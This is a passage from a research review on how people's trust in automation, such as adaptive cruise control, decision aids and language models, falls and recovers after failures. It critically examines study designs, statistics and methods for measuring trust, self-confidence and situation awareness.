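In the first study, the malfunction lowered trust by 0.63 points, and one faultless manoeuvre restored it. The researchers tested for this fall and recovery with a quadratic contrast, which compares the middle rating with those on either side. They reported the size of the effect as partial eta squared, the share of variation an effect accounts for once other effects are set aside. It was 0.51 after the malfunction in the first study (p = 0.001) and 0.36 for the uninformed group in the second (p = 0.039), both large by the usual conventions.

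Trust also rose over the drive in groups that saw no malfunction. In the first study, it rose from 4.88 to 5.72, or 0.69 standard deviations. By the end, trust was slightly higher in the malfunction group than in its comparison group (d = 0.28, p = 0.449). In the second study, the uninformed malfunction group finished slightly lower than its comparison group (d = 0.32, p = 0.446). Kraus and colleagues take this as evidence that a single malfunction does no permanent damage to trust. With 11 to 16 people per group, however, they could easily have missed a moderate lasting loss.

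Part of the drop in trust after the malfunction may have come from the questionnaire. Just after the malfunction, participants also answered questions about the car's reliability, predictability and competence, which were not asked at most other points. Kraus and colleagues suggest that these questions may have made people more critical, since trust also dipped slightly at the same point in two of the groups without a malfunction. In the first study, that dip was 0.11 points, so the malfunction itself probably lowered trust by about half a point.

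The first study also included take-over requests, in which the car reaches a limitation and prompts the driver to resume control. Average trust across all 31 participants was 5.52 before the first request, fell to 5.28 during the manual driving that followed and returned to 5.52 after the next automated manoeuvre. The requests had a smaller effect on trust (partial eta squared 0.16, p = 0.025) than the malfunction did.

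Trust did not recover after a second request at the end of the drive. It fell from 5.72 to 5.12 and then to 5.02 in the group without a malfunction, and from 5.99 to 5.80 and then to 5.50 in the group with one. A second request may lower trust for longer than the first, but the researchers took only one rating after the automation resumed control, and it was the last of the session. They also cite earlier work in which repeated requests caused no permanent decrease in trust.

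### Whether a warning prevents the dip

In the second study, trust fell by 0.47 points after the malfunction among participants who had not been told about it beforehand, but by only 0.08 among those who had. Kraus and colleagues conclude that transparency can prevent the fall. The warning also did little to lower initial trust. Before the main drive, average trust was 5.19 in the informed groups and 5.33 in the others, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.63).

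However, the researchers tested the groups separately and found a significant dip in only one, which doesn't establish that the dips differed. A rough calculation from the published means and test statistics gives p = 0.14 for the difference between the two V shapes. The result is promising, but with groups of 11 and 12 people, it could still be due to chance.

Unlike the rest, the informed participants had both heard an explanation and been through an emergency stop during practice. The first study helps a little to separate the two. Everyone in it had experienced a malfunction during practice without learning its cause, and trust still dipped when another one occurred. Experiencing a failure during practice therefore doesn't seem to be enough to prevent the dip, although the two experiments differed in other ways too.

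This finding appears to conflict with the Japanese simulator studies in the Department for Transport's review, in which prior information did not help after a malfunction. The conflict may partly reflect differences in terminology, because Kraus and colleagues could tell people what would cause the malfunction and how the car would react. A problem that a manufacturer can describe this precisely is close to a limitation by the definitions used here.

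### Early and late failures

If a failure comes early, users have little good experience to set against it. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey studied the effect of this in *Misuse of automation* (2010), in which 88 engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life support system. When something broke, an automated aid offered a diagnosis, which the students could check against the system's readings before accepting. The researchers had warned them always to check.

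Two of the four groups worked with the aid for two hours, during which it made 20 correct diagnoses. One group received its first wrong diagnosis at the very end, while the other received one at the start and another at the end. Both groups rated the aid's trustworthiness on a ten-point scale before each half-hour block and after the last one.

In the group with the early failure, trust fell sharply and was still low after five correct diagnoses. It recovered slowly over the next ten but never reached the level of the other group. The researchers estimate that it took about 20 good experiences to make up for one early failure. The figure is approximate because the last rating before the second failure came after about 15 correct diagnoses.

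In the other group, trust rose for most of the session, then dropped to slightly below its starting level when the aid failed, so a long record of success did little to protect trust. The second failure in the early-failure group caused a smaller drop than the first, perhaps because those students no longer expected the aid to be perfect.

The students who had seen an early failure regained their normal level of trust, but their checking did not return to normal. Throughout the session, they looked at 97.4% of the readings needed to verify a correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0% in the other group. This caution was useful. Across all four groups, only 2 of the 44 students with an earlier failure accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 without one. Calling this a harmful loss of trust would be misleading, because the students were doing what the researchers had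 told them to do.

A more recent experiment with an AI image classifier seems at first to suggest the opposite. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked 364 people to imagine working as military operators or social media moderators. Each saw the classifier's verdict on 14 images. Most participants saw one false alarm, either first, last or at a random point. A separate group of 117 people had rated how serious such errors would be, so the researchers could compare severe errors with mild ones.

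Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after the last image. Trust averaged 2.72 when the last verdict was a severe error and 3.35 when it was a mild one. Timing alone made less difference, with averages of 3.11 after an error at the beginning and 3.01 after one at the end. The combined effect of severity and timing was clear in the full analysis (p = 0.005) but weaker without the participants who had seen no error (p = 0.08). In direct comparisons, a severe late error significantly reduced trust only in the military scenario.

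Freel and colleagues collected only one rating, at the end, so they couldn't tell whether late errors hurt trust more or whether people had no time to get over them. Participants who saw an error at the start had 13 correct verdicts afterward to help them forgive it, and some wrote that they had. The spacecraft experiment avoids this problem because students gave ratings throughout, and its results suggest that early failures can keep trust down for a long time. A late failure may look worse in a final rating even if an early one lowers trust more over the whole session.

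Participants also had to imagine how severe the errors were, because nobody was in danger. The same was true in the Ulm simulator, where the car stopped safely by itself. A driver who nearly hits a real car at 110 km/h is frightened as well as made aware that the automation can fail, and might take longer to regain trust than any of these participants did. Researchers can't safely stage such a near miss on a public road.

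### Reliability that changes gradually

Automation can also get better or worse gradually, without a single memorable failure. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (2024), asked people to identify the dominant colour in each of a series of images, with a recommendation from an automated aid. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for another.

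Trust fell in the group whose aid got worse, but also in the group whose aid got better. In a second experiment, reliability rose from 70% to 100%, and this time trust increased. The researchers conclude that trust is hard to recover once people have used an unreliable system, and that people should not start using automation until it is reliable enough.

The starting accuracy of 50% is extreme, because with two colours to choose from it is no better than a coin toss. People were therefore right to ignore the aid at first. The researchers, at Dalhousie University's Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab, suggest that participants didn't change their minds when the aid improved because they had decided early on that it was useless and stopped paying attention to it. Participants also received no feedback on their answers, and the images were hard to judge, so they had little chance of noticing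 that the aid had become perfect.

Two follow-up experiments by members of the group tested parts of this explanation. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, kept the two schedules but asked participants to answer once before seeing the recommendation and again afterwards. This let the researchers measure dependence directly, as the share of disagreements in which a participant switched to the aid's answer. They analysed data from 80 of the 139 people they recruited, excluding those whose unaided accuracy was close to chance.

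This time, trust stayed about the same in both groups, but dependence tended to rise as the aid got better and fall as it got worse. The changes were small, and neither trend was significant by itself, but the difference between them was (p < 0.001). The participants' final answers also became more accurate with the better aid. This alone does not show that they relied on it more, because someone who follows the aid equally often throughout will still do better when its advice improves.

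In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence in Dynamically Reliable Automation*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) then told 80 participants the correct answer after every trial. Trust again stayed flat as reliability changed, which suggests that a lack of feedback was not the only obstacle. The group that started with a perfect aid reported higher trust throughout, even though by the end its aid was no better than chance and the other group's was always right.

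The evidence for this difference is probably weaker than the reported p < 0.001 suggests. The test has 452 degrees of freedom for error, far more than a two-group comparison of 80 people allows, so the analysis seems to have treated repeated ratings from the same person as independent.

Holland and Neyedli propose that feedback stabilised trust, since trust had fallen in both of the original groups. But trust had also stayed flat in the 2024 follow-up, where participants received no feedback. The change in procedure, the different participants or chance could explain the difference from the original groups just as well. The only consistent result across all three experiments is that trust did not rise as the aid improved from 50% to 100%.

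### Trust and behaviour in front of a stationary vehicle

Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the motorway example. Participants, some of whom already used ACC, drove twice in a simulator, once with ACC and once manually, and came upon a stationary vehicle in their lane on both drives. The risk of collision was higher with ACC for both experienced users and newcomers.

Researchers need the manual drive to tell how much of the danger came from ACC and how much from the difficulty of the situation. But drivers who met a stationary vehicle on the first drive may be looking out for one on the second.

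Drivers' trust before the event was not linked to how they handled it in this experiment, but they could still have lost a lot of trust afterwards. The result is therefore compatible with the dip in trust in the Ulm studies. It is also a reason to record braking, distance to the vehicle and use of the system alongside the ratings, as the spacecraft and colour experiments also suggest.

### Explaining recovery, no change and lasting decline

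Several differences between the experiments could explain why trust recovered in some, stayed flat in others and kept falling in a few. Researchers have tested some of these explanations directly by varying one condition within an experiment. The evidence for the rest comes from comparing experiments that used different tasks and participants.

| Possible explanation | Direct test so far | What is still missing |
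|---|---|---|
| Prior information | Yes, by Dzindolet and colleagues and by Kraus and colleagues | Larger groups, and a test of explanation without practice |
| Repeated failures | Partly, because some participants met two | Groups that differ only in the number of failures |
| Early experience | Yes, by Reichenbach and colleagues | A random choice between starting at 50% and starting at 70% |
| Severity | Yes, by Freel and colleagues, with imagined consequences | Ratings over time after an error with a real cost |
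| Feedback | No, only comparisons between experiments | Groups with and without feedback on the same task |
| Length of follow-up | No | Ratings over days or weeks after one failure |

Repeated failures may explain the steady decline in trust in the three-description experiment. In the Ulm studies, the malfunction occurred only once and faultless driving followed immediately. But the descriptions, the systems and the time between ratings also differed, so comparing the two can't show whether repetition caused the decline.

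The lack of follow-up is the biggest gap for studying learned mistrust, which by definition persists over later use. Kraus and colleagues, Reichenbach and colleagues, and Freel and colleagues all took their final rating in the same session as the failure. Trust that recovers within minutes could fall again overnight, when people have had time to think about what might have happened, or it could keep rising for weeks.

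Recovery of trust in the laboratory may also depend on seeing the automation work again, which all participants did in these experiments. In Ulm, the procedure returned participants to automated driving after the malfunction, and the spacecraft aid kept offering diagnoses whether or not the students trusted it. At home, a driver can leave ACC off for good. A researcher could test whether this matters by letting one group choose whether to use ACC after the near miss and requiring another group to keep using it. If trust recovered only in the second group, lasting mistrust would be due less to the failure itself than to the lack of later experience with ACC working.

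## Collecting trust and confidence ratings

If a researcher asks the motorway driver "How confident are you now?" a week after the near miss, the driver could rate their confidence in ACC, in their own driving or in their memory of the event. The near miss may have lowered one of these and raised another, so researchers need to ask about each separately.

| Quantity | Example | Possible effect of the near miss |
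|---|---|---|
| Trust rating | "How far do you trust ACC on the motorway?" | Falls, because ACC did not brake |
| Self-confidence | "How well would you keep a safe distance without ACC?" | Rises if the driver is pleased to have braked in time, falls if they think they reacted late |
| Stated system confidence | A display showing that the system is 90% certain the lane is clear | None, because it comes from the system |
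| Answer confidence | "How sure are you that the car ahead was stationary?" | Depends on what the driver noticed |

Answer confidence mostly matters in tests of situation awareness. Stated system confidence is what the system displays, not a rating, so the researcher records it and then finds out whether the user believed it.

### Weighing trust against self-confidence

Lee and Moray found in 1994 that operators tended to use automatic control when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control when their self-confidence was higher, so researchers should record both. In Lee's experiments with the pasteurisation plant, a time-series model based on the two ratings and each operator's bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers. The model also worked in a further experiment with different faults, and the biases corresponded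 to operators' general attitudes towards automation.

In a much simplified form, a person uses the automation when

trust − self-confidence + bias > 0

where a positive bias is a standing preference for automation. In this invented example, the driver has no bias and rates both quantities from 0 to 100:

| Occasion | Trust in ACC | Self-confidence | Difference | ACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening commute before the near miss | 85 | 50 | +35 | On |
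| Evening commute a week later | 65 | 50 | +15 | On |
| Saturday morning, well rested | 65 | 75 | −10 | Off |

The near miss lowered the driver's trust in ACC by 20 points, but the driver still uses it on the commute home because they are tired and trust their own driving even less. On Saturday, the driver trusts ACC no less but switches it off. A researcher who logged use only on the commute would conclude that the near miss had no effect.

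The subtraction only makes sense if both ratings are about the same task. Most people would rate themselves highly as drivers in general, but perhaps not at holding a steady gap in heavy traffic for an hour. The ratings can affect whether operators use the automation, as the formula implies, but use can also affect the ratings. An operator who runs a pump by hand gets practice, which may raise self-confidence.

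### Long questionnaires and single questions

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published one of the best-known trust questionnaires in 2000. Yang, Schemanske and Searle adapted its 12 items for a decision aid in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021). Five items express distrust, such as "I am wary of the automated decision aid", and the others are mostly positive, such as "The automated decision aid is dependable". Researchers reverse the scores on the negative items, then average all the items to get a single trust score.

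Averaging 12 answers makes the score less sensitive to a slip or misreading on any one item. However, some items fit simple machines badly. A driver may not know how to rate whether ACC "behaves in an underhanded manner". Another item covers familiarity with the system, and someone can be very familiar with a system without trusting it.

The eight-item version of Muir and Moray's questionnaire that Yang and colleagues used has separate questions about whether the aid does its job, how predictable it is and how much faith the user has in it for future situations. Comparing the answers could help to explain a fall in trust. After the near miss, the driver might find ACC just as predictable in queues but have less faith in it elsewhere.

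A single question about trust takes only seconds to answer, so researchers can repeat it throughout a session. Yang and colleagues used a slider that ran from "I don't trust it at all" to "I trust it completely". Repeated answers show when trust changed but not which aspect of it changed, and people may interpret "trust" differently.

### Forty ratings from each person

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, 75 people looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each. They then spent four minutes writing down what they knew about four famous people, which made the pictures harder to remember. In each of 40 trials, they saw two pictures and chose the one they had seen before. They rated how sure they were, saw an automated aid's recommendation and made a final choice. After learning whether the final choice was right, they rated their trust in the aid with the slider, which the researchers converted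 to a scale from 0 to 100.

The aid was correct 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew that it was imperfect but not how often it was wrong. The researchers calculated the change in trust from each trial to the next and sorted the changes by who had been right:

| First choice | Aid | Final choice | Mean change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
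| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |

Failures lowered trust by more than successes raised it (p < 0.001). On these averages, it took roughly three correct recommendations to make up for a wrong one. That is far fewer than the 20 or so that Reichenbach and colleagues estimated for an early failure of the spacecraft aid, but people in this experiment saw failures often and had heard that the aid was imperfect.

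The final outcome also affected trust. When participants were initially right and the aid was wrong, trust fell by 5.0 points if they ended up with the wrong answer and by 3.7 if they kept the right one (p = 0.01). Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, because the aid made the same error in both cases. A good outcome did not significantly increase the trust gained from correct advice (p = 0.29).

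Changes in trust also depended on whether the person had been right without help. Correct advice raised trust more if the person had first been wrong (p < 0.001). When both the aid and the final choice were wrong, trust fell by 5.0 points if the person had first been right and by 4.2 if they had first been wrong, a marginally significant difference (p = 0.07). Yang and colleagues conclude that trust and self-confidence are probably not independent, but their comparison is based on whether people's answers were right, not on how confident they felt.

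Participants chose whether to follow the aid, so the outcomes were not randomly assigned. Those who went from a right answer to a wrong one had switched on the aid's advice. They may have been less sure of themselves on those trials, or may have trusted the aid more beforehand and so had more trust to lose. Either difference could explain some of the outcome bias.

There were only two pictures to choose from, so when a person and the aid were both wrong, they had picked the same one. The −4.2 in the table is therefore the drop when the aid wrongly confirmed a person's mistake. In the −5.0 case, the aid contradicted a correct answer and the person gave way. The marginal result therefore compares cases that differ both in whether the aid agreed with the person and in whether the person's first choice was right.

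A follow-up, *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction*, avoided this problem by offering five answers per question, so that the person and the aid could choose different wrong answers. Thirty-five students did 60 trials in which they tried to recognise a rotated image. Trust fell most, and final performance was worst, when the aid confirmed a wrong answer. The second-largest fall in trust came when the aid contradicted a right answer.

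This reverses the order in the first experiment, possibly because two choices from five options rarely match by chance, so agreement is more reassuring, and more annoying when it turns out to be false. In the follow-up, trust also fell further when the final answer was wrong, which supports the original result on outcomes.

Yang and colleagues also gave both questionnaires at the end of their experiment, which allows a comparison with the slider. These are the mean scores out of 100:

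| Aid's reliability | Slider after the last trial | Jian and colleagues' scale | Muir and Moray's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56.6 | 50.6 | 53.3 |
| 80% | 73.8 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| 90% | 81.6 | 64.9 | 72.1 |

All three measures rose with reliability, but by different amounts at each step. The slider rating was 17 points higher at 80% reliability than at 70%, while the questionnaire scores rose by less than 4 points. Between 80% and 90%, the questionnaire scores rose more than the slider rating.

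The gap between the 70% and 90% groups was roughly 1.2 standard deviations on both the slider and Muir and Moray's scale, and 0.8 on Jian and colleagues' scale. The slider's single question was therefore no less sensitive here than the 12 questions in Jian and colleagues' scale. Reliability had no significant effect on how much trust changed each time, so the differences at the end probably built up because a less reliable aid failed more often.

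### What repeated asking can hide

Frequent ratings may not capture every change in what people think. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed data from 240 people who used AI help for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 trials, participants learned whether the AI had been right and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right in future. The rating did not change in 67.3% of cases, and it moved by less than 5 points in 76.4%.

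People may leave a rating unchanged even when their belief has shifted, because they round to the nearest ten, don't bother to move the slider for a small change, or get tired of answering. About 37% of ratings moved on the first three trials of a task, compared with 29% to 33% later, which fits fatigue but would also happen if people were making up their minds. Participants who never moved their rating weren't simply right from the start, since by the end of a task their ratings were about 30 points away from the AI's true accuracy on average, compared with about 21 points for other participants.

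These unchanged ratings can make an average misleading. Overall, participants changed their ratings by about half as much as a statistical benchmark (a slope of 0.494). Among only the ratings that changed, the slope was 0.949, close to the benchmark. Biswas and colleagues warn against concluding that people respond almost perfectly once they respond at all, because the second slope excludes every rating that stayed the same. Similarly, an average fall of 5 points after a failure could mean that everyone's rating fell by 5 points, or that one person in ten dropped by 50 while the rest stayed the same. People are likely to stop using the system only in the second case, so researchers should report how many ratings changed as well as the average.

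Asking for ratings repeatedly may also change the answers. Kraus and colleagues suspected that additional questions made their simulator participants more critical. A participant who expects to rate a system every minute will probably watch it more closely than an ordinary user would, and others may repeat their previous answer to seem consistent. Researchers could test for this by asking half the participants for a rating after every trial and the other half only before the failure and at the end. If the final ratings match, the extra questions probably did little harm.

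### Distinguishing a correction from undertrust

A trust rating of 60 and a reliability of 80% are in different units, which is the calibration problem described in the first section. Researchers can avoid it by asking participants to estimate reliability, with a question such as "Of the next 100 cars that cut in ahead of you, how many will ACC slow down for in time?"

Suppose ACC works in 90 of 100 cases, and a driver who estimated 99 sees it fail. Lowering the estimate to 90 would correct the driver's error, but lowering it to 60 would underestimate the system by 30 points. A driver might also correctly estimate 90 and still give a low trust rating because the other 10 cases are dangerous.

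The true number has to come from tests of the system under the same conditions. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* makes the same point about calibration in general. That study didn't measure the system's performance, so it recorded only whether users thought their trust was appropriate, and someone who trusts a system far too much could easily think so.

An individual driver may also have seen an unusually good or bad run of events, and shouldn't be blamed for an estimate that fits what they saw. Biswas and colleagues' benchmark takes this into account:

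new estimate = (S × p + c) / (S + c + f)

Here p is the person's initial estimate, c and f are the numbers of successes and failures they have seen since, and S is how many observations the initial estimate is worth to them. A driver who starts at 95% with S = 10 and then sees one failure should move to 9.5/11, or about 86%. A fall to 50% would be an overreaction, given what this driver believed before. To work out S, the researchers asked people beforehand what they would believe after a single right or wrong answer.

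The formula suits errors that occur roughly at random. But if the automation has a fixed limit, such as the one on stationary cars at 110 km/h, a single failure can justify an estimate of zero for that situation.

*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (*Human Factors*, 2026) examines sensitivity and calibration separately. People are sensitive if they give higher estimates for more reliable systems, and well calibrated if their estimates are close to the true reliability. For example, users who estimate 60% and 80% for systems that are actually 75% and 95% reliable have noticed the full difference between the systems, but underestimate both by 15 points.

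The study varied how much experience users had with a decision aid and how noticeable its errors were. Both could greatly affect how reliable users think the aid is after a failure. One error in five trials suggests a reliability of 80%, while one in 100 suggests 99%, and an error that users don't notice doesn't lower their estimate.

*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier research that found users often underestimate imperfect automation, perhaps because they expect it to be perfect and overreact to its errors. But Yu and colleagues (2019) found that people's trust in a simple decision aid started at different levels and approached the aid's true accuracy after a series of interactions. An underestimate soon after a failure is therefore weak evidence of learned mistrust unless it persists.

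### When ratings and behaviour diverge

Ratings might miss changes in trust that show in people's behavior. Petkac, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation*, looked for such changes in videos of 25 drivers, each of whom went through eight near misses in a simulated automated car. The car behaved identically for everyone, but one group heard that it was a Level 2 system, which they had to supervise constantly. The other group heard that it was a Level 3 system, which would do all the driving but might ask them to take over.

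The Level 2 and Level 3 groups gave similar answers on two trust questionnaires. Their respective averages were 3.56 and 3.70 on Jian and colleagues' scale, and 6.88 and 8.53 on Chancey and colleagues' scale (p = 0.19). Petkac and colleagues also coded drivers' hand positions around the time of each collision alert, from 1 for hands at rest to 5 for a hand at the top of the wheel. The Level 2 group averaged 3.60 and the Level 3 group 2.45 (p = 0.007). The researchers interpret higher hand positions as lower trust and conclude that behaviour can show differences that do not appear in questionnaire answers.

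A simpler explanation is that the researchers had told the Level 2 group to keep their hands on the wheel. The paper acknowledges that this instruction may have affected the result, but it makes it hard to attribute any of the difference to trust. The questionnaire results may also be consistent with the behaviour. The difference on Chancey and colleagues' scale is about half a standard deviation in the same direction, and an experiment with 25 people would usually miss an effect of that size.

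Hand position also correlated poorly with the ratings within each group. The only significant correlation was in the Level 3 group, where drivers who reported less distrust held their hands higher, the opposite of what the researchers' interpretation predicts. The researchers tested several correlations, so this one could be due to chance.

Drivers raised their hands as the alert approached, which the researchers take as a sign of falling trust. The effect was tiny, and the reported p = 0.03 seems to come from the uncorrected degrees of freedom. With the correction the paper describes, p would be about 0.08.

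The experiment still shows why the timing of trust questionnaires matters. The video covered the seconds around each alert, but drivers filled in the questionnaires only before and after the whole series, so the questionnaires could have missed a brief loss of trust. Petkac and colleagues also report that the two questionnaires measure only weakly related aspects of trust, so a fall on one doesn't guarantee a fall on the other.

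### Confidence stated by the system

Some systems display a confidence level with their answers, and users can lose trust in that number as well as in the answers. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence of how long such a loss can last. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a confidence percentage. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then found out whether they were correct.

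For most questions, the confidence percentage was a good guide, ranging from 45% to 85% for right answers and from 20% to 55% for wrong ones. But on questions 11 to 15, one group saw only wrong answers, with confidence between 70% and 100%. The percentages were informative again for the remaining 45 questions.

People who had seen the confidently wrong answers later bet about 5 cents on average, while a control group bet 7 cents. They were also less accurate at judging whether the AI's answers were right (78% against 89%). Their bets showed no sign of recovery, averaging 5.4 cents up to the 40th question and 5.3 cents after it. Seeing right answers given with low confidence reduced trust less.

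The drop in bets did not grow steadily with the number of confidently wrong answers. In an analysis comparing each person's bets before and after those answers, bets fell by 0.5 cents after one, which was not statistically significant, 1.4 cents after five and 0.9 cents after nine. When only the maths answers or only the trivia answers were confidently wrong, people bet less on both kinds of question, though the drop was larger for the affected kind.

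The bets are an indirect measure of trust. Participants could bet that an answer was wrong, so a small bet shows that they were unsure of their own judgement about the AI, not necessarily that they expected it to be wrong. The lower bets were reasonable at first, since nobody had told participants that the bad run was over. The experiment took less than seven minutes on average, so it provides little evidence about trust over days or weeks.

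Those participants saw the right answer after every bet. Without feedback, many people don't notice that a system's confidence is misleading. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people identified cities from photographs with an AI that was 70% accurate and whose average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Only 29% of people with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident, and 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups.

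People's behaviour differed in ways that trust ratings alone would not have revealed. They followed the overconfident AI's wrong advice more often and rejected more of the underconfident AI's correct advice. Help from the well-calibrated AI improved their accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, compared with 7.2 for the overconfident AI and 6.5 for the underconfident one.

In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was over- or underconfident and gave them feedback on each answer and on its overall performance. About three quarters now recognised the problem, but they also trusted the AI's predictions less, even though it was as accurate as before. The average trust rating fell from 5.22 to 4.42 for the overconfident AI and from 4.99 to 4.42 for the underconfident one. People who had learned that the AI's confidence percentages were wrong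 seem to have concluded that its answers were worse too. The same kind of feedback did not significantly change trust in the well-calibrated AI, so feedback alone probably didn't cause the fall.

Participants rejected more of the overconfident AI's correct advice than in the first experiment, and the help did not improve their results overall. These comparisons are between separate experiments, so differences between the participants may have contributed. The findings are still consistent with *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, in which displaying an automated system's confidence did not help people use it more accurately.

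### Language models after errors

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give wrong answers and argue for them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a model that misleads them. Students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model was always right for some students, right half the time for others and always wrong for the rest. In the fifth, it disagreed with the student, and the researchers recorded whether the student switched to its answer.

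In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the second they did not. A third assigned students at random to receive feedback or not, and ended with the question that each student had been most confidently right about. These are the shares who adopted the model's answer in the fifth conversation:

| Final question | Feedback, model always right before | Feedback, model always wrong before | No feedback, model always right before | No feedback, model always wrong before |
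|---|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about (experiments 1 and 2) | 95% | 61% | 90% | 89% |
| One the student was sure about (experiment 3) | 67% | 21% | 38% | 48% |

Students who received feedback relied much less on a model that had misled them, but the model's record made no significant difference to how much the other students relied on it. Students started out trusting and became more sceptical only when they saw evidence of errors, so those without feedback had little reason to change.

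Even with feedback, 61% of unsure students followed a model that had been wrong four times out of four. Each question had only two possible answers, so they would have done better to choose the opposite of its recommendation. When students were sure of their own answer, only 21% followed it. These figures come from separate experiments, but they fit Lee and Moray's account, under which people may rely on a source they distrust if they have even less confidence in themselves.

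In the second experiment, students' ratings again did not match their behaviour. They rated the always-right model as being wrong less often than the always-wrong one (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but both models persuaded them equally often. Students apparently had some idea which model was worse but did not act on it, or they may have formed that opinion only when the researchers asked.

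Jones and colleagues used GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, for the first experiment. Each student took part in a single session. The instructions described the model only as "an advisor", so some students may not have realised they were talking to an AI. In a fourth experiment, people followed advice from a language model more often than advice from another person (83% against 65%).

Outside the laboratory, people don't always say that errors have reduced their trust. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about "hallucinations", which are plausible but false statements by a language model. Of the 187 who used such models, 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss.

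Respondents had to recall how their trust had changed, because nobody had rated it beforehand. About a third had never knowingly encountered a hallucination or weren't sure whether they had, so some of those who reported no change may have had nothing to react to. Others seem to have lost trust during the survey, which included an example of a hallucination. Some also said that their trust depended on what was at stake, which a single question about trust in ChatGPT would not capture. One respondent trusted the information completely if a mistake didn't matter, but only 70% to 80% if it had to be correct.

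A model's tone can also be misleading. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites research in which English-language models were less accurate when they used words that express certainty. Explicit warnings don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual tokens (words or parts of words) made users agree with the AI more. Showing it for the AI's whole answer, or for relations within that answer, did not increase agreement but made users less confident in their own answers.

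Users who saw uncertainty about relations also did fewer internet searches and checked fewer of the sources provided. The display may have made them doubt themselves and so rely more on the model without trusting it more. Researchers can distinguish this from an increase in trust only if they collect trust and confidence ratings both before and after users see the display.

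## Measuring situation awareness before and after a failure

A week after the near miss, the motorway driver may trust ACC less but watch the road more closely. Measuring situation awareness as well as trust can show whether the driver has become better at supervising the car. A researcher who collected only trust ratings might conclude that the failure had only done harm.

Drivers who trust a system have less reason to watch it. In the AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (2023), drivers paid significantly less attention to driving with partial automation after six weeks of getting used to it, at least on simpler roads. The spacecraft students checked more readings after an early failure, which suggests that a failure can sometimes reverse this decline. But a failure could also reduce awareness, because a driver who keeps looking at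 the dashboard to see whether ACC has detected the car ahead may miss a motorcycle in the next lane.

Task performance is only a rough guide to situation awareness. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between the two. A driver may understand that ACC won't stop for a stationary car and still brake too late. Another driver may notice nothing and avoid a crash only because the car moves off.

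### Questions during a frozen simulation

The best-known way to test awareness directly is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Researchers work out what a person needs to know to do the task and write questions about it. During the task, they stop the simulation at an unpredictable moment and blank the screens. The participant answers some of the questions from memory, and the simulation resumes. The researchers compare the answers with the simulator's record of the situation when it stopped.

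Suppose they freeze the motorway scenario one second after the van changes lane. The driver might answer like this:

| Level of awareness | Question | Driver's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | What is directly ahead in your lane? | A stationary car | A stationary car |
| Understanding | Is ACC slowing down for it? | Yes | No |
| Anticipating | How fast will you be going in two seconds if you do nothing? | About 70 km/h | 110 km/h |

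This driver was looking at the road but had the wrong mental model of ACC. Someone reading a text message would probably have got all three wrong. A total score alone would not show this difference, so the researchers should analyse the levels separately.

The questions can also teach people what to look for. A driver who has just answered a question about stationary cars will probably watch for them, so their awareness will seem to improve even without a failure. Researchers can reduce this problem by mixing in questions about other things and using a different set after the failure. Half the participants should get the sets in the opposite order, in case one is harder. Researchers still need a comparison group that answers the same questions without a failure.

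Freezing the task may affect performance too. Endsley found no significant effect of brief freezes, but McGowan and Banbury found in 2004 that interrupting a hazard-perception test made drivers do worse on it. The method also can't be used while people are driving on a real motorway.

SAGAT nevertheless has the most evidence behind it. Moens, Lydon and Cucurachi examined 14 systematic reviews covering 38 tools for measuring awareness, and concluded in 2026 that SAGAT may be the best current practice. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Endsley found that SAGAT detected an expected difference in awareness in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended. She invented the technique, so she isn't a neutral judge, and her count of successful studies doesn't show how large the differences were.

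### Questions answered in real time

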